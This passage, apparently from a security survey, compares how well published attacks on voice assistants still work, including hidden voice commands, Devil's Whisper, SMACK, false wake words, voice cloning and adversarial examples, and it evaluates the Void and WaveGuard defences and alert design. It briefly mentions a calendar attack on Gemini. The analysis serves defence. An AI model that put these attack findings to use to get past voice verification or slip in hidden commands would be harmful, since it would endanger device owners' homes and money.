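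A designer also needs to know which published attacks still work. In 2023, Wang and colleagues examined six techniques: cloned voices, backdoors, false wake words, garbled speech, adversarial examples and short disturbances played while the user speaks. Their targets included Siri, Alexa, Bixby, Cortana and Google's assistant, along with the online transcription services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. None of the six targets the microphone or language understanding.

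The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded for each of four attacks on speech recognition. The first results column is for files sent to Google's online service, and the others are for sounds played through a loudspeaker.

| Attack | Google, file | Google Home | Echo | Siri | Bixby | Cortana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Voice Commands | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Speech with short stretches reversed | 9 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
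| Devil's Whisper | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SMACK | 8 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Devil's Whisper, which had worked for all ten commands on an Echo in 2020, had lost the most effectiveness. To find out why, Wang and colleagues mixed ordinary spoken commands into the same music at the same power. The assistants recognised all of them, so the music was not drowning out the commands. The researchers suspect that the devices' initial processing removes the attack's calculated changes.

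SMACK did better because it changes the rhythm and intonation of clear speech and adds no noise, but it can only make a recogniser transcribe words that sound similar to the ones spoken. Every assistant responded to some false wake words, and the three most effective for each device worked in 70% to 100% of attempts. People might mistake these for the real wake word too, so it is doubtful whether the recognisers made an error.

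Every voice-cloning method got past SpeechBrain, an open-source verification model, but clones made by voice conversion or from a short sample never woke Siri or Bixby. Even with the best method, at least half of the clones failed to wake them. Wang and colleagues suggest that these assistants learn how the owner says the wake phrase as well as what her voice sounds like. In 2026, Hong and colleagues attacked the same type of model that SpeechBrain uses, ECAPA-TDNN, so the high acceptance rates they found are weak evidence that Siri would accept the same clones.

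Adversarial examples aimed at speaker recognition fooled the models they were made for in all ten attempts, but never fooled Siri, Bixby or Google's assistant. To work over the air, they needed a disturbance about as strong as the voice. Even when the noise had only about a third of the power of the speech, Siri recognised just 20% of replayed wake phrases in the owner's voice, and Bixby recognised none. Responding poorly to noisy speech protects these assistants from such attacks, but also makes them harder to use in a noisy kitchen.

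Cheng and Roedig wrote in 2022 that countermeasures against hidden voice commands were lacking. Much of the resistance that Wang and colleagues found a year later seems to be a by-product of efforts to improve recognition and prevent accidental activation. Ten attempts are also too few to show that an assistant is immune, because an attack that works one time in five would fail all ten attempts in about 11% of tests.

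The team also tested two published defences. Void rejected 23% of live commands, far more than expected from its earlier results, and let through 26% of simple replays. WaveGuard alters a recording, for example by lowering its sampling rate and raising it again, and checks whether the transcript changes. It stopped eight of ten Devil's Whisper examples but only three of ten from SMACK, because clear speech survives the alteration.

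### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies cover the stages unevenly. At the text-to-intent stage, the calendar attack worked on Gemini itself. At the sound-to-audio stage, the SUAD results cover only wake phrases on phones. The AudioHijack and 2026 cloning tests did not include complete assistants. The 2025 survey by Kamel and colleagues reviews attacks without testing household assistants.

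None of these studies repeats the 2023 comparison on current smart speakers. The evidence is oldest for skill squatting and for hidden commands played aloud to a complete assistant. A manufacturer should therefore test these attacks on its own product before paying for a defence against them.

### Alerts that rely on a person noticing

Perception-based classes are more useful than pipeline stages when the defence depends on a person noticing the attack. Bispham and colleagues relay advice to unplug a smart speaker before leaving home and to keep it away from doors and windows. An owner who is at home will probably hear a plain-speech attack and can cancel the order or close the garage door. Being at home helps little if the attack is silent or hidden in music, whichever pipeline stage it corrupts.

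For attacks that people cannot recognise, the assistant has to warn the owner. It can announce that it is opening the door or send a message to her phone. A spoken warning needs a minimum volume that no voice command can change, or an attacker could silence it first, as in SurfingAttack. The warning also has to come early enough for the owner to act. Delaying the door's opening by ten seconds would give her time to stop it, but she would have to wait ten seconds every time she used it.

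People would learn to ignore alerts if they received too many. If every command triggered an alert, a household that gives 20 commands a day and suffers one attack a year would receive about 7,300 alerts a year, of which one would be useful. It makes more sense to reserve alerts for actions such as opening doors and spending money. Choosing those actions depends on how much harm each could do, which neither classification records.

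For automatic detectors, the stages are usually more informative, because they identify the signal or transcript to check. Liveness detection is an exception. The liveness detector Void caught silent, garbled and clearly spoken attacks from three different stages, so whether a loudspeaker produced the sound predicts Void's coverage better than either classification does.
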